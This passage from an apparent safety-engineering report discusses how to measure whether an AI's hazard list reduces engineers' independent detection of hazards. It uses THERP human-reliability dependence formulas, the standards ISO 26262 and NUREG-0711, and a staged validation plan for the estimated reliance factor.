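Planting errors in a live analysis is risky. If a researcher deletes a safeguard from the care robot's documents and nobody notices, someone could build the robot without it. Deleting a correct entry from the AI's list is safer because the design documents stay accurate. Someone outside the team should record each deletion and restore the entry before anyone relies on the list. In a project that lasts months, designers act on early drafts, so that person may have to restore the entry within days.

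Some tests are too risky for live work. Marking a critical hazard "low", for example, could affect a purchase or design decision before the researchers correct the rating. They can run those tests on copies of old projects.

Asking engineers for consent can make the tests less realistic. Engineers can agree to occasional tests without knowing when they will happen, much as airport screeners know about the false images, but that knowledge may keep them more alert than usual. Secret tests avoid this, but engineers who discover one may become less willing to report their own mistakes. If a company runs announced tests permanently, the extra alertness becomes part of the workflow it is measuring, which removes much of the problem.

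### What happened to an earlier set of assumed numbers

Safety engineers have faced a similar measurement problem in human reliability analysis (HRA), which estimates how often people will make mistakes in work such as running a nuclear plant. When one operator checks another's work, the analyst has to decide how much an error by the first operator raises the chance that the checker also makes one. The 1983 handbook for THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, gave five formulas for this, in which p is the checker's error rate when the two errors are independent.

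| Dependence | Checker's error rate after a first error | Rate if p is 1% | Equivalent r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 1% | 1 |
| Low | (1 + 19p)/20 | 6% | 0.95 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p)/7 | 15% | 0.86 |
| High | (1 + p)/2 | 50.5% | 0.5 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 0 |

Two people who each make an error 1% of the time would both do so once in 10,000 cases if their errors were independent. Under moderate dependence, both would do so about once in 660 cases.

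The last column treats the AI's omission as the first error and the engineer as the checker. Each formula is a weighted average of p and certain failure. If the weight on certain failure is a, the engineer finds (1 − a) × (1 − p) of the hazards the AI missed, compared with 1 − p unaided, so r is 1 − a.

The four rough estimates of r in earlier experiments, from 0.28 to 0.60, are closest to high dependence. The robot's break-even value of 0.67 falls between moderate and high dependence. If an analyst chose between those two labels by judgement alone, that choice would determine whether they concluded that the AI's list helps or harms.

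The formulas also show why an r measured on individuals can't simply be applied to a team. Suppose two robot engineers both read the AI's list, and each has an r of 0.5. If the list doesn't make their misses overlap, the pair's r is 0.69. It falls to 0.56 under high dependence and to 0.44 if they miss exactly the same hazards. The break-even r is also higher for a pair. Two unaided engineers with independent misses would find 19.5 of the 20 hazards, leaving the AI so little to add that their break-even r is about 0.96. Real engineers' misses overlap even without AI, so the true figure is probably lower, but a team still has less to gain from the list than one engineer.

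*Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) reports that THERP's weights of 5%, 14.3% and 50% had no documented basis. The THERP handbook recommended revising them as data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades. Kim (2022) describes the evidence for dependence between human errors as scarce. Analysts have also applied the formulas between separate tasks, although the handbook gave guidance only for steps within one task.

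Yang and Park made a first attempt to estimate the weights by having students operate a simulated nuclear plant. They chose students because professional operators rarely made errors on the simplified simulator. For eight pairs of actions, the estimated weights ranged from 20% to 100%, all above the handbook's value for moderate dependence.

Those estimates are probably too high. Each pair had only 12 to 16 trials, and both actions had failed together in at least one of them. A pair that never failed together would have given a weight of zero. The researchers also assumed that an action fails 0.1% of the time when nothing has gone wrong before it, but one of the actions failed in a third of all trials. Using that rate as the action's baseline would lower one estimate from 53% to 30%.

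The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also took part in a much larger test of HRA. In NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014), organisations from ten countries compared the predictions of different HRA methods with the performance of real crews in a full-scale simulator at Halden in Norway. Several of the methods used parts of THERP, but the study tested each method's predictions as a whole and did not test the weight for moderate dependence separately. A method can predict a crew's failures well even if that weight is wrong, because another wrong assumption can offset the error.

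In 2021, the NRC published a newer model that accounts for how a first failure changes the circumstances of later actions. That is closer to how an AI draft might affect an engineer, since the draft can change what they look at and how much time they have. But Yang and Park report that the field still relies on the THERP equations. Siddique's 0.8, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.6 could stay in use for a similarly long time if companies put them into safety cases before anyone has tested them.

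### What standards ask for

Under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, companies consider whether a faulty software tool could introduce an error into a product or fail to detect one, and how likely they are to catch the fault. If a company relies on an engineer to catch it, r matters a great deal. Siddique argues that such tool qualification, in ISO 26262 and the more general IEC 61508, addresses whether the tool is correct, not how it affects its user.

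A newer document, ISO/IEC TS 22440-1, has an annex on AI-based software tools. It was still a committee draft when Siddique cited it in March 2026. According to Siddique, the draft has the same gap and doesn't distinguish between working arrangements, so it wouldn't require a company to show that engineers still search beyond the AI's list.

Nuclear guidance comes closer because it calls for evidence about people as well as machines. Stein describes NUREG-0711, an NRC guide to reviewing human factors in nuclear plants, under which applicants should justify what they automate and demonstrate that operators can take over when automation fails. But the guidance covers the companies the regulator oversees, not the regulator's own staff when they review documents with AI. Stein says guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency has the same limitation.

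None of these documents, as Siddique and Stein describe them, calls for measuring how AI output affects the reviewer. Stein proposes that organisations track how often reviewers change the AI's findings and how many deliberately inserted errors they catch in blind tests. The second measure is much more informative, since reviewers may change fewer findings simply because the AI has improved.

### A staged validation plan

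The best test of a borrowed value is to predict the next result before collecting it. Suppose earlier studies give an average r of 0.5, and a new study will measure it with a standard error of 0.06. If the true value varies between settings with a standard deviation of 0.05, about 95% of new results should fall between 0.35 and 0.65. The range would be somewhat wider if the earlier average were uncertain. This prediction is useful because a result could easily contradict it and because the whole range is below the robot's break-even value.

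With a standard deviation of 0.15 between settings, the range becomes 0.18 to 0.82, and almost any result would fit.

The researchers should change one thing at a time before they change everything, or they won't know why a prediction failed.

| Stage | What is new | What a failed prediction would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing, apart from a fresh sample of similar engineers | The original value was unreliable |
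| 2 | The team | Each team needs its own measurement |
| 3 | The system | The value applies only to similar machines |
| 4 | The AI tool | Each major version needs a new test |
| 5 | Team, system and tool together | The changes interact, so separate tests aren't enough |
| 6 | Live work for at least a year | Laboratory values can't support claims about daily use |

Before each stage, the researchers should publish the predicted range, the scoring rules and the smallest study that could contradict the prediction. They should also record rival predictions, including the r of 1 implied by Radpour's calculation, the 0.10 implied by Siddique's example, and a simple average of earlier results, which may do better than either. If using measured values for framing, attention, retention and time doesn't predict r better than that average, there is no reason to include them in a safety case.

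A result above the predicted range is also a failure, even though it looks like good news. The planted hazards might have been too easy, or the engineers might have guessed when they were being tested. The company should investigate before claiming that its engineers resist the AI's influence.

If r falls below the break-even value in live work, the company should stop showing engineers the list before they search. It can still use the AI to look for gaps after they have recorded their analysis. Analyses completed under the old workflow also need a second search by an engineer who has never seen the AI's list, starting with the most dangerous systems.
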